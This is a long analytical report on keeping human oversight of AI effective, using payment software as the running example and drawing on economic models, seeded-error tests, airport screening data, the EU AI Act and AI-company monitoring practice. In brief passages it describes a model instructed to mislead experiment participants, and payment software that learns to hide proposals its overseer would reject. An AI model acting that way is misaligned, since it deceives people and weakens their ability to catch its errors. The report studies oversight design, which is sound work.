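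Catalini and colleagues cite evidence that demand for entry-level workers has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the first step of their argument but doesn't show a shortage of experienced verifiers. In their model, people can also practise in simulations, which could replace some of the lost work.

Their conclusion depends most on AI being a poor substitute for human verifiers. They argue that an AI checker will share the blind spots of the AI it checks, but they assume the size of this effect. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, an automated classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. AI may take longer to replace people in judging whether a decision fits a company's priorities, since the company has to decide what those priorities are.

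### Skills people have given up safely

People have handed arithmetic to calculators and route-finding to satellite navigation without losing control of their budgets or journeys. A driver who can't read a map still chooses her destination and can tell when she has arrived. A shopkeeper who has forgotten long division can check a total on another calculator. Both have lost the ability to do the task unaided, but they can still reject a bad result and get a better one.

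In Krakauer's model, someone who learns arithmetic before getting a calculator can keep the skill, while someone who gets the calculator first may never learn it. The model also predicts that tools whose workings people can reconstruct in their heads, such as maps and abacuses, preserve skill better than tools whose workings are hidden. He cites a three-year study in which the more people used satellite navigation, the more their spatial memory declined. By his account, a language model can build skill if users reconstruct and verify its answers, and erode it if they just accept them.

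The driver's case suggests that people can safely lose a skill if they can recognise a bad result without it and have time to find a replacement. If an autopilot disconnects mid-flight, the pilot can recognise the problem but has no time to find someone else to fly. Mitchell and colleagues also distinguish search engines, which return results for the user to evaluate, from agents, which take actions that she is expected to authorise.

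Like a calculator, payment software does some work that doesn't depend on anyone's priorities. It can match invoices to purchase orders, and a second program can check the result, so the manager could safely forget how to do this by hand. Ranking suppliers does depend on priorities, so two programs could rank the same suppliers differently without either making a factual mistake. If the manager no longer knew which suppliers the company most needed to keep, she couldn't tell which ranking to choose.

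## Whether a less aligned or less reliable AI would keep people attentive

If people stop checking an AI because it serves them well, a company could try making it serve them slightly worse. Economists have studied a firm that holds back its AI so that an employee keeps working. They have also shown why an adviser who disagrees with a decision maker can be more useful than one who agrees. Most of these arguments rely on people responding to incentives, so only parts of them apply to payment software.

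### A firm that gains from a worse AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds an AI to Aghion and Tirole's model. The AI investigates in place of the principal, without effort, and with probability q it finds the project she would choose herself. A human worker also searches, and his favourite project gives her a share α of her best payoff. In this model, α therefore describes the worker's alignment rather than the AI's, and only the worker has to exert effort.

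Suppose an AI chooses a company's weekly payment run. When it finds no good run, it reports this and the company uses a clerk's proposal instead. The clerk's search matters only when the AI has failed, so he searches until (1 − q)b equals the marginal cost of his effort, where b is what he gains from his favourite run. In the example Athey and colleagues work through, b is 1 and the clerk ends up finding a run with probability 1 − q. If the best run is worth 1 to the firm, it earns

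q + (1 − q)²α.

The table shows the results when α is 0.8.

| AI's success rate (q) | Clerk's success rate | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 100% | 0.80 |
| 0.375 | 62.5% | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 |

Improving the AI hurts the firm until q reaches 1 − 1/(2α), and the firm does no better than with no AI until q reaches 2 − 1/α. A well-aligned clerk makes the problem worse, because the firm loses more when he slackens. If α is 1, any imperfect AI leaves the firm worse off than having none. Every improvement helps the firm if α is 0.5 or less, or if the clerk's effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality.

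Athey and colleagues distinguish four types of AI that a firm might choose.

| Type | Who decides | What the firm wants from the AI | When this suits the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI | The highest success rate available | The AI is close to perfect |
| Augmentation | Worker | A higher success rate | The AI is weak, and a well-aligned worker barely slackens as it improves |
| Unreliable | AI | A lower success rate than is possible | The AI is fairly strong, and a less aligned worker slackens sharply |
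| Antagonistic | Worker | Proposals the worker dislikes | The AI is weak, and a well-aligned worker slackens sharply |

The antagonistic AI is the strangest of these cases because it can earn the firm more than an aligned one. Suppose the clerk has the final say, b is 0.8, and his favourite run is worth 0.8 to the firm. With no AI, he finds a run 80% of the time and the firm earns 0.64. Suppose the firm then adds an AI that finds the firm's best run 40% of the time, and that run is worth 90% as much to the clerk as his favourite. He searches less because he can rely on the AI, so his success rate drops to 51% and the firm earns 0.60. Now suppose the AI instead proposes runs that are worth 0.8 to the firm but only 10% as much to the clerk as his favourite, because they bring him a week of angry phone calls. He searches hard to avoid them, so he succeeds 77% of the time and the firm earns 0.69.

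The firm can lose from better AI because the clerk makes the effort to search while the firm gets much of the benefit. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), Athey described the work as a response to organisations' need to motivate people differently once AI does part of their jobs. A finance manager who checks for her own benefit doesn't need this motivation, and she gains from better software as long as she knows how good it is. The case for holding back an AI therefore applies to hired reviewers, and perhaps to a manager whose checks benefit other people, but not to a well-informed principal who checks for her own benefit.

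The clerk also looks for runs of his own and never inspects the AI's. He is useful only because the AI reports when it has found nothing. Athey and colleagues' unreliable AI therefore leaves more cases to the worker, rather than confidently proposing more bad runs.

### Why disagreement makes human advisers work harder

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies an adviser who would want the same decision as the person he advises if they both knew the truth, but who starts with a different guess about it. Suppose a manager thinks her company should set aside £50,000 for suppliers this week, and her adviser thinks it should be £60,000. Both are equally unsure, and any evidence he finds would move each of them halfway from their own guess towards the figure it suggests. He expects the evidence to point to £60,000 on average, so he expects it to move her to £55,000.

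An adviser who agreed with the person he advises would gain from evidence only because it reduces uncertainty. The adviser who disagrees also hopes to persuade her. If losses grow with the square of the error, and the typical error in both the guesses and the evidence is £10,000, he gains two and a half times as much from finding evidence, so he searches harder.

The adviser has another reason to search if the principal can't see whether he found anything. He does hide some low figures, so when he comes back with nothing, she suspects he is hiding one and sets aside less than £50,000. He can avoid that suspicion by finding evidence he is willing to show her. Che and Kartik found that the principal still benefits from a small difference of opinion, because she gains more from the extra searching than she loses from what he conceals.

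A difference in values works less well. An adviser who agrees with the manager about the facts, but always wants suppliers to get £10,000 more than she does, expects evidence to leave that gap unchanged. If she can see the results of his search, he searches no harder than an adviser who shares her values. If he can hide them, he searches harder to avoid suspicion but also conceals more. In Che and Kartik's numerical example, the person being advised loses from small differences in values and can gain only from large ones. Their theory therefore gives little support for adding a small amount of misalignment, even with human advisers.

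Disagreement also does not necessarily make the principal more attentive. When Che and Kartik let her investigate as well, her gain from doing so is proportional to the chance that the adviser finds nothing. If disagreement raises his chance of finding something from 50% to 80%, that gain falls by 60%. She makes better-informed decisions but investigates less herself. The benefit of disagreement also depends on her keeping the authority to decide, because an adviser who can decide for himself does not need to persuade her.

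*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gave a different reason for wanting opposition, which *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates. Suppose a company is deciding whether to pay its suppliers earlier, later or on its present schedule. It can't tell how hard a clerk has looked for evidence, so it pays him a bonus if the schedule changes. He has a 50% chance of finding a good argument for paying earlier and the same chance of finding one for paying later. If he finds both, they cancel out and the schedule stays the same.

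The clerk has a 50% chance of the bonus whether he looks for one argument or both, because the second search is as likely to cancel an argument he has found as to supply one he was missing. So he looks for only one. The company can solve this by hiring two clerks and giving one a bonus only if it decides to pay earlier, and the other only if it decides to pay later. Each clerk then has a 25% chance of a bonus if both search, and no chance if he doesn't search himself.

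*Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) describes an informed decision maker who picks a project and an implementer with different tastes who has to carry it out. This dissent encourages the decision maker to rely on objective information and makes the choice more credible, but it can also weaken the implementer's motivation. For example, if clerks had to call every supplier whose payment was late, a manager who wanted them to make the calls properly would have a reason to choose a payment run she could justify to them.

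These mechanisms work only on someone whose effort depends on what he expects to happen. Payment software with a fixed success rate doesn't search harder because it disagrees with the manager, and it doesn't carry out a payment run carelessly because it would have preferred a different one. A company can instruct one copy to look for reasons to pay early and another to look for reasons to pay late, without giving either a bonus. The incentive problem could return if a vendor trained the software based on which decisions it led to, because it might then learn to stop looking once it had one good argument.

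Opposition can also help without making anyone search harder. Beniers and colleagues cite a 1986 model by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts in which interested parties can conceal information they already have but can't falsify it. A principal who doesn't notice omissions is more likely to hear everything if the parties' interests conflict, because one will reveal what another would rather hide. This could help a finance manager who can't tell which payment runs her software left out.

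*When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?* (Evans and Reiche, 2023) compares experts biased against the decision the principal would make on her own (contrarians) with experts biased towards it. When only coarse information is available, the contrarian gathers more information and is more useful. The expert who leans the principal's way is better when the truth is most likely to lie near the middle of a symmetric range and either detailed information is easy to get or the expert already knows everything. A highly capable AI seems closer to this second case, so better AI may weaken this argument for contrarians.

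### What it would cost to make the software worse

A company could degrade the software's values, its accuracy or both. In the quadratic example, if α were lowered from 0.95 to 0.5, the manager would again be informed about 55% of runs, but she would be worse off by 0.26. Checking the well-aligned software just as much would leave her worse off by only about a third of that. Deliberate misalignment makes sense only if the company has no less harmful way to get her to check.

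A less aligned AI also causes the harm that the checks are meant to catch. At an α of 0.95, the software proposes four to five unwanted runs in every 100. At an α of 0.5, it proposes 45, of which the manager catches about 25 and signs about 20. Her suppliers would be treated far worse, even though her record of catching bad runs would look much better.

The company couldn't avoid this by keeping the change secret, because a manager who overestimated α would check too little and sign even more unwanted runs. If the company told her, it would have to explain why she shouldn't have the better version. It could instead falsely tell her that well-aligned software was badly aligned. That would harm her less than real misalignment, but it would stop working once she had checked enough runs to learn the truth.

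Making the software less accurate causes a different kind of loss. If α stays at 0.95 and the software's success rate falls from 90% to 47%, the manager is again informed 55% of the time and loses about as much as before. She now signs an unwanted run in only about 1% of weeks. But in 24% of weeks neither she nor the software finds a good run, so nobody gets paid. This assumes that the software reports when it has failed. If it always proposed a run, many of those weeks would produce mistaken payments instead.

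Factual errors may also train people to notice the wrong kind of problem. A manager who keeps finding misread invoice totals gets practice comparing documents. She gets much less practice noticing that the software has put large suppliers ahead of fragile ones, which she would need to catch if its priorities stopped matching hers.

The losses from these approaches grow as AI gets better. In Athey and colleagues' example with α at 0.8, a firm that does without AI to keep its clerk working gives up nothing if the best available AI succeeds 75% of the time. It gives up 0.15 if the AI succeeds 95% of the time and 0.20 if the AI is perfect. They conclude that the firm should then use the AI and let it decide. A firm that held back would also have to compete with firms that didn't. The losses may also fall on people outside the firm. A hospital that used a worse diagnostic system to keep its doctors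 alert would miss some of its patients' illnesses.

### Whether people notice a worse adviser

These calculations assume that the manager has accurate beliefs about how good the software is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people had to find this out for themselves. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

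In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the participant's original answer. It persuaded over 95% of participants if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in half of them, and 61% if it had been wrong in all of them. Some might have switched anyway because they felt unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have done so by chance. The model therefore still had considerable influence after four errors in a row.

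Participants who never saw the right answers didn't learn which assistants to trust. Across the experiments without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that had always been right 38% of the time. A company that degraded its AI to keep reviewers alert would therefore also have to show them its mistakes, and the finance manager seldom gets such feedback.

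Participants who did get feedback noticed that the bad assistant was often wrong, but they couldn't tell why. They rated honest mistakes and instructions to mislead as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale), even though the researchers had told the model to mislead them. People who can't tell these causes apart might respond to an AI with worse values as if it were only less accurate, or the reverse, and so look for the wrong kind of error.

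The experiment measured persuasion, so it doesn't show how much effort people put into checking. Participants also couldn't look anything up, whereas the manager can open an invoice. But the results don't support the idea that an unreliable AI automatically makes people careful.

### Keeping the AI good and adding an opposing case

A company can also have the software, or a second system, produce an argument for a different payment run, without changing the software's values or accuracy. The manager would then see an option she might never have looked for, and the main proposal would be no worse.

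AI may be better suited to playing devil's advocate than people are. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people made to take this role often argue weakly because they don't believe what they are saying. It also describes an earlier experiment in which a language model challenged groups working on risk predictions. The groups examined the information more carefully, and their decisions improved under the right conditions.

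Opposition can also make people reject good advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people in Japan made 50 yes-or-no predictions with one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. They predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. The table shows the results with three advisers when a participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

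| Task | Advisers | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong | Switched to the right answer when the majority was right | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 21% | 90% | 57% |
| Income | One dissenter | 60% | 46% | 51% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 42% | 54% | 53% |
| Reoffending | One dissenter | 75% | 31% | 47% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 32% | 59% | 57% |
| Dating | One dissenter | 65% | 37% | 48% |

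When one adviser dissented, people were more likely to stick with their own answer, whether or not it was right. This doesn't prove that dissent made their decisions worse. Tsuchiya and Baba didn't assign any adviser to dissent, and the advisers disagreed because they had learned different rules. They probably disagreed more often on difficult cases, where it made sense to trust the majority less. Having three advisers instead of one raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task and also helped in the dating task. Five advisers brought no further improvement, and when they split three to two, seeing their advice didn't make people significantly more accurate.

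A system that always argues the opposite side lacks one advantage of those dissenters, because its disagreement isn't a sign that the case is difficult. If α is 0.95 and the payment software always knows the answer, a system that objected to every run would be right only one time in 20. The manager would gain as little from studying the objections as she did from checking the runs, and she could soon start ignoring them too.

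An adviser that objects selectively would be more useful. Suppose a second system objects to 80% of the unwanted runs and 5% of the acceptable ones. It would object to about 9% of all runs, and nearly half of its objections would be right. If the manager investigates after seeing the proposal, with the same quadratic cost as before, she would be informed on 46% of the runs with an objection and 1% of the others. Overall she would still be informed on 5% of runs, as she was without the second system. But because her attention would shift to the runs with objections, the share of all runs that were both unwanted and signed would fall from 4.8% to 3.2%. The second system would also gain some real authority, since she would hardly investigate the runs it let through.

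*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares showing people an AI's advice with a method in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. Across ten datasets, the separate method was more accurate, mainly because it led people to accept more of the AI's correct answers. People seldom changed their minds when correct advice contradicted them, whereas an independent second person tended to side with the AI when it was right. Under this method, the finance manager would prepare her own payment run before seeing the software's. She would stay in practice, but she would have to do all the work that the software was supposed to save her.

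## How to design and test oversight of a well-aligned AI

Preparing every payment run by hand would keep the finance manager informed, but it would defeat the purpose of the software. Requiring her to approve every run takes much less work, but it doesn't change any term in the checking condition, (1 − αe)B = g′(E). She can obey the rule by signing forty payments in two minutes. A course that reminds her to be careful has the same weakness, because she still gains just as little from an hour of checking.

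To get a reviewer to check more, a company has to raise B (her gain from the right choice), reduce g′ (the effort of learning a little more), or correct her belief about α. Alternatively, it can accept that she won't check much and limit the damage from decisions she doesn't read. All of these options take resources, and a manager who knows α and bears all the losses herself already checks as much as she should. The remedies are worthwhile when the reviewer might be wrong about α, when α might fall later, or when the person checking doesn't bear all the losses.

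### Rewards for catching seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that a company places in the work under review to see whether the reviewer catches it. Suppose the manager hands the checking to a clerk who starts out informed about 14.5% of runs, as she was when α was 0.95 and e was 0.9. The company plants a mistake in 3% of runs, pays the clerk R for each one he catches, and corrects any he misses before the money leaves. Being informed now earns him an extra 0.03R on average, so in the quadratic example

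E = 0.145 + 0.03R.

In the earlier example of skill loss, a manager stayed in practice if she was informed about at least 30% of runs. Bringing the clerk up to that level takes a reward R of about 5.2, where the best run is worth 1. The net loss is only 0.012 per run, after subtracting the extra effort from the improvement in the runs. Raising E to 0.55, the level that an α of 0.5 would produce, takes a reward of 13.5 and loses 0.08 per run. A modest target therefore loses much less than trying to restore all the checking that better alignment removed.

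This reward doesn't shrink as alignment improves. Even with perfectly aligned software, the clerk would be informed about 25.5% of runs, compared with 10% without seeded errors. Yin and colleagues showed that pay based on the accuracy of the final output has to rise without limit as real errors become rare. Seeded errors avoid this problem because the company chooses how common errors are.

The clerk could also collect every reward by objecting to every run without reading it. That would earn him 0.155 per run for no work, so the company has to penalize false alarms. Deducting 0.2 for each one would be enough here. The company has to plant unwanted rankings as well as misread invoices, so it has to decide which suppliers it wants to protect.

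Random audits can work in a similar way, but their effect depends on what the auditor examines. Suppose an auditor redoes one run in ten and the company fines the clerk if he signed an unwanted one. Only 4.5% of runs are unwanted, so the fine has to be about 34 to motivate him as much as the reward of 5.2 does. If α rises to 0.99, the fine has to be about 170. The auditor could instead ask the clerk which contracts he opened and which alternatives he considered. A clerk who signed a good run without reading it would fail that audit, so its effect doesn't depend on the software making mistakes.

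Audits of the runs themselves are more useful for measuring α. If an auditor fully investigates ten random proposals, she will find at least three unwanted ones about 95% of the time when α has fallen to 0.5, but only about 1% of the time when it is still 0.95. Such audits would soon correct a manager who badly overestimated the software's alignment. Small declines are much harder to detect, since telling an α of 0.95 from 0.90 with reasonable confidence would take around 150 audits, or nearly three years of weekly runs.

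### What airports have learned from seeded errors

Airports already test screeners with planted threats on a large scale. Their screening machines project stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto the scans of roughly 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the machine immediately shows whether it was projected. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

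One purpose is to make threats less rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they also looked at fewer objects in each image and decided sooner that it contained no target. The checking condition predicts that people put in less effort when they rarely find anything, though habit could produce the same pattern.

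In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores reflect how well screeners find real threats. They analysed 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing the covert tests.

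The scores still overstated how well the screeners performed, because they caught a larger share of projected images than of real items. In earlier research at another airport, screeners judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic. Average scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners got better at finding weapons or because they came to recognise the stock images. A company that plants errors in payment runs should therefore keep changing the errors and occasionally run a more realistic test.

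Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per screener gave a rough measure of performance. On average, it took 214 to reach the reliability usually recommended when a score has consequences for the person. A clerk who reviews forty payments a week, with errors planted in 3% of them, would see about 62 planted errors a year and need nearly three and a half years to reach 214. A small company would do better to score its reviewers as a group, or to plant errors more often, than to punish one clerk for a bad quarter.

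The study is good evidence that seeded errors can measure attention, but not that they increase it, because it doesn't compare screening with and without projected images.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants AI companies to test their own staff in this way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting flawed proposals from AI agents, such as one to begin a large training run, and reporting the share that staff override. Pistillo and colleagues point out that clinical laboratories in the United States must process test samples alongside patients' samples, without being told the known results, or face sanctions. Apollo has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the staff who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic's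 experiment with dangerous commands tested people in the role of ordinary users rather than reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that such tests probably overstate how much people catch in normal work, because reviewers who suspect a test behave differently.

### Choosing which decisions to check

A company can send the manager only the decisions where B is large, instead of paying for more of her attention. It can also use contingent delegation, in which the software acts first and she can reverse its decisions later. In Aghion and Tirole's version, reversing a project that has already started costs c, so the principal leaves even an unwanted project alone if the stakes turn out to be smaller than c.

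Suppose that of every 100 payment runs, 90 would be worth £500 each to the company and 10 would be worth £20,000 each, while an unwanted run is worth nothing. Suppose also that α is 0.95, a full check takes £100 worth of the manager's time, and reversing a run costs £2,000 in bank charges and in repairing relations with suppliers.

| What the manager checks | Cost of her time | Gain from correcting runs, after reversal costs | Net gain |
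|---|---|---|---|
| Every run, before payment | £10,000 | £12,250 | £2,250 |
| Large runs, before payment | £1,000 | £10,000 | £9,000 |
| Large runs, after payment | £1,000 | £9,000 | £8,000 |

Checking a small run costs £100 and gains £25 on average, so she should not check small runs. For large runs, checking before payment is better than checking afterwards by £100 a run, unless the delay costs more than that. In general, acting first and checking later is better when the delay costs more than (1 − α)c. This threshold falls as alignment improves, so better alignment strengthens the case for letting the software act first.

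That holds only if she can reverse the action for less than the reversal is worth. A bank may be unable to recover money sent to a fraudster's account, in which case a later check is useless. Changes to a supplier's bank details therefore need approval in advance, even when the software is very well aligned.

Other proposals use similar criteria. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, from Google DeepMind, recommends stricter controls on acts that are hard to undo, such as executing a trade or deleting a database, than on drafting an email. It also suggests delegating more freely when the result is easy to verify. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) adds time pressure and exposure to attackers. Invoices from new suppliers are highly exposed to attackers, because a fraudster can design one to fool the software.

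People need to approve an AI agent's consequential actions before it takes them. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) note that a checkpoint after a payment "records consent too late". They examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly described records of what the agent did, 6 described where checkpoints fall, and only 2 described how to recover from a bad action. They deliberately chose detailed documents, and companies may have controls they don't disclose. But a finance director who relied on such documents would learn far more about reconstructing a bad payment than about preventing one. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers can't reliably catch an agent's errors from its finished output alone, which is another reason to place some checks partway through a task.

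Contingent delegation also depends on how quickly somebody can respond. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. They also calculate that at Anthropic, where staff review about 50 transcripts of AI activity a week, a sudden surge of 5,000 flags would take nearly two years to clear at that pace. Staff would presumably work faster in an emergency.

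Choosing which decisions to check by their stakes has its own drawback. In the payments example, between four and five small unwanted runs in every 100 go through unseen, and the manager learns nothing about how the software handles small suppliers. She could find out by checking a random sample of small runs, even though each check would cost more than it saved.

The dividing line can also move. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) models an organisation that combines an AI's recommendation with one from an independently validated process. The organisation gives the AI more weight as validated evidence in its favour accumulates, regardless of the AI's stated confidence. In simulations, this policy outperformed simpler ones when the AI was good or improving. When the AI stayed poor, a simple rule that moved decisions back towards the validated process did better. Dixon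 tested the policy on simulations and historical market data, so the results don't show whether managers would follow it. The organisation also has to keep paying for the validated process.

### Limiting what the AI can do

Limiting an AI's discretion can protect a principal who never checks its work. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, where the AI may be aligned or hostile, capping how often a fully informed AI acts reduces the possible gain and loss equally. Restricting the AI's information in one direction can work better than such a cap.

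Suppose four in nine requests for early payment would each gain the company £900, and the other five would each lose it £900. If the software has full information and may approve four ninths of the requests, the company gains £400 per request when the software is aligned and loses £400 when it is hostile. A manager who gives slightly more weight to the worst case than to the best should approve nothing.

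Now suppose the software can use its data to identify requests that are certain to be good, but cannot single out any group in which fewer than a third are good. The manager lets it approve one request in six. Aligned software then gains £150 per request. Hostile software chooses the worst group it can find, where a third of the requests are good, and loses £50 per request. The possible gain, which was equal to the possible loss, is now three times as large.

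For requests that are usually good, the restriction should be reversed. The software should have data that can identify clearly bad requests but only limited ability to single out good ones, because a hostile system would refuse them. Fudenberg and Liang also find that a principal should rely on the AI first where the odds are closest to her threshold for saying yes. If 44%, 70% and 10% of requests from three types of supplier are good, a manager who becomes more cautious should stop using the software for the 10% group first and the 44% group last.

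These limits are expensive when the software is well aligned. In the example, they cost £250 of the £400 that aligned software could have gained per request. Data that is informative in only one direction may also be hard to find. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment for future work, so their results don't show how to limit software with an α of 0.95. Limits also give the manager less reason to check, because an unwanted decision can do less harm.

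### Using several reviewers

If each reviewer independently catches 70% of errors, two catch 91% between them and three catch 97.3%. Cymek (2024) gives this calculation in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, but explains that real teams may catch fewer because people often do less when they know somebody else is doing the same job. The same free-riding makes two partners check less than one owner in Aghion and Tirole's model with quadratic costs.

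Cymek asked people to search simulated mammograms for rare targets, either alone or as one of two inspectors working in sequence. When the second inspector could see the first one's marks, the second spent significantly less time searching than the first. When the marks were hidden, there was no sign of reduced effort. In both cases, pairs found more targets than people working alone. Each experiment was small, with about 20 people working alone and 40 in pairs. Cymek also describes an earlier study in which people checked a document that a colleague had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors when the colleague was highly reliable, but not when the colleague was less reliable.

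A company can therefore hide the first clerk's verdict from the second and reward each for the seeded errors he catches himself. That reward doesn't shrink when the other clerk also checks the run. If each clerk is independently informed on 30% of runs, at least one is informed on 51%. In the quadratic example, their combined effort costs 0.09 per run, compared with 0.13 for a single clerk who is informed on 51%. However, the company has to pay two sets of rewards.

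Reviewers with different aims may also free-ride less. Aghion and Tirole note that conflict between superiors can give each one more reason to investigate instead of relying on the other's recommendation. A treasurer who wants to hold on to cash and a purchasing manager who wants to keep suppliers happy would each have something to lose by trusting the other. But the agent may learn to play them off against each other.

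If one of the reviewers is another AI, its errors may overlap with those of the AI it checks. Ghanem proposes measuring this overlap by dividing the share of the AI's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently seeded errors it misses. If a reviewing AI misses 30% of the payment software's own errors but only 10% of seeded errors, the ratio is 3, and a test with seeded errors alone would make the reviewer look much more useful than it is. A human reviewer's errors can also overlap with the software's if she reads its verdict before forming her own.

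### Cheaper checks and regular practice

Evidence that makes a check quicker reduces g′, although earlier calculations showed that the saving has to be large to keep up with better alignment. In the instructions for Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, looking up a figure took three minutes and missing an error lost ten hours. Nine lookups covered every figure in a draft, so a full check took 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. If direct links to the source cut each lookup to one minute, that threshold would fall to 1.5%.

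A partial check can also be worthwhile when a full one isn't. With a single lookup, the reviewer caught about a third of the planted errors, because it was good at guessing which figure might be wrong. By Lijo's figures, that lookup is worthwhile when more than about 1.6% of drafts contain an error. The reviewer still used partial checks less than it should have. The finance manager could likewise open the three riskiest payments in each run, especially if a second system that objected only to doubtful runs showed her where to look.

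Explanations are less reliable than direct evidence. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that took an action may also write the explanation and confidence statement that justify it.

Practice without the software keeps g′ from rising. If the manager prepared one run in ten entirely by hand, she would lose about 0.04 per run on average in the quadratic example. This is more than the loss from the modest reward for seeded errors, but the practice also gives her an independent run to compare with the software's. She could reduce the loss by practising on old runs, though she would then learn nothing about the software's current priorities. It isn't clear how much practice would be enough. The Polish endoscopists' unassisted detection rate fell even though they still did many examinations without AI.

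### Telling who really decides

Many companies could easily count how often people overrule their AI, but a low count could mean several things. The table shows three managers who each overrule about 0.7% of proposals.

| Situation | Congruence (α) | Chance the manager is informed | Unwanted proposals she signs | Seeded errors she catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent software, careful manager | 0.993 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
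| Good software, manager who seldom looks | 0.95 | 14.5% | 4.3% | 14.5% |
| Poor software, manager who almost never looks | 0.5 | 1.4% | 49% | 1.4% |

Testing these managers with seeded errors can show the difference between them. Dividing a manager's override rate by the share of seeded errors they catch also estimates the share of proposals that are unwanted. For the second manager, the estimate is 0.7% divided by 14.5%, or about 5%. If seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones, as they are at airports, the estimate will be too low.

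Payment software trained on the manager's approvals could also learn to hold back proposals she would reject. It might have learned the company's priorities, or only which payments attract her attention. Either would lower the override rate, but she could tell which it was by comparing the software's payment runs with runs someone prepared without it.

Aghion and Tirole also suggest finding out whom people in the organisation try to win over. If suppliers who want earlier payment still call the manager, they presumably think she decides. Once they start rewording their invoices to suit the software, they have concluded that the software decides.

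Asking the manager for the strongest alternative to a proposal shows whether she knows enough to argue against it. An auditor could compare her answer with a run prepared by hand. She should answer before she sees the software's explanation and without AI help, since a chatbot could easily write a convincing objection for her. Ghanem similarly recommends recording a person's judgement before revealing the machine's output, and comparing override rates with the machine's measured error rate.

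Companies can also count the mistakes found after review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether a person reviewed each sampled output, how much AI helped with the review, and when any defect surfaced. Counting mistakes works better for factual errors than for unwanted priorities. A supplier will complain about a payment to the wrong account, but nobody may notice that a better payment run was available.

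### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

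These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment has moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most systems in the listed high-risk areas, without changing the human-oversight duty, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). For high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is August 2028. Article 14 would cover an AI system that helps an official decide whether to refuse a disability benefit, but it would not normally apply to the finance manager's software, because supplier payments are not on the list.

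Article 14 protects formal authority and part of the capacity to override, but its requirements deal much less with whether anyone uses them. An official can understand the system, have a stop button and know about automation bias, yet still sign every refusal unread because checking hardly ever changes the result. Knowing about the bias would help him if he overestimated the system, but not if he judged it correctly and checked little because a mistake would harm the applicant rather than him.

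The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Cymek's results suggest that the second person should not see the first one's answer. But two people can both confirm a match without looking closely, so a regulator would still need something like seeded errors to know whether the rule works.

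Liability could give organisations a stronger reason to check an AI's work. Aghion and Tirole describe a growing view among legal scholars that a superior's responsibility for harm should depend partly on real authority, so that a director who oversees fewer activities is more liable for each one. Applying this principle carelessly to AI would reward a company for giving one official too many cases to read.

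### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026, AI companies began giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic announced in October that it had given such access to six staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. An evaluator's job is to examine the AI and the company's safeguards whether or not the company's staff trust them. In the checking condition, B is higher for the evaluator because its reputation depends on what it finds or misses and it gains nothing from a faster product launch.

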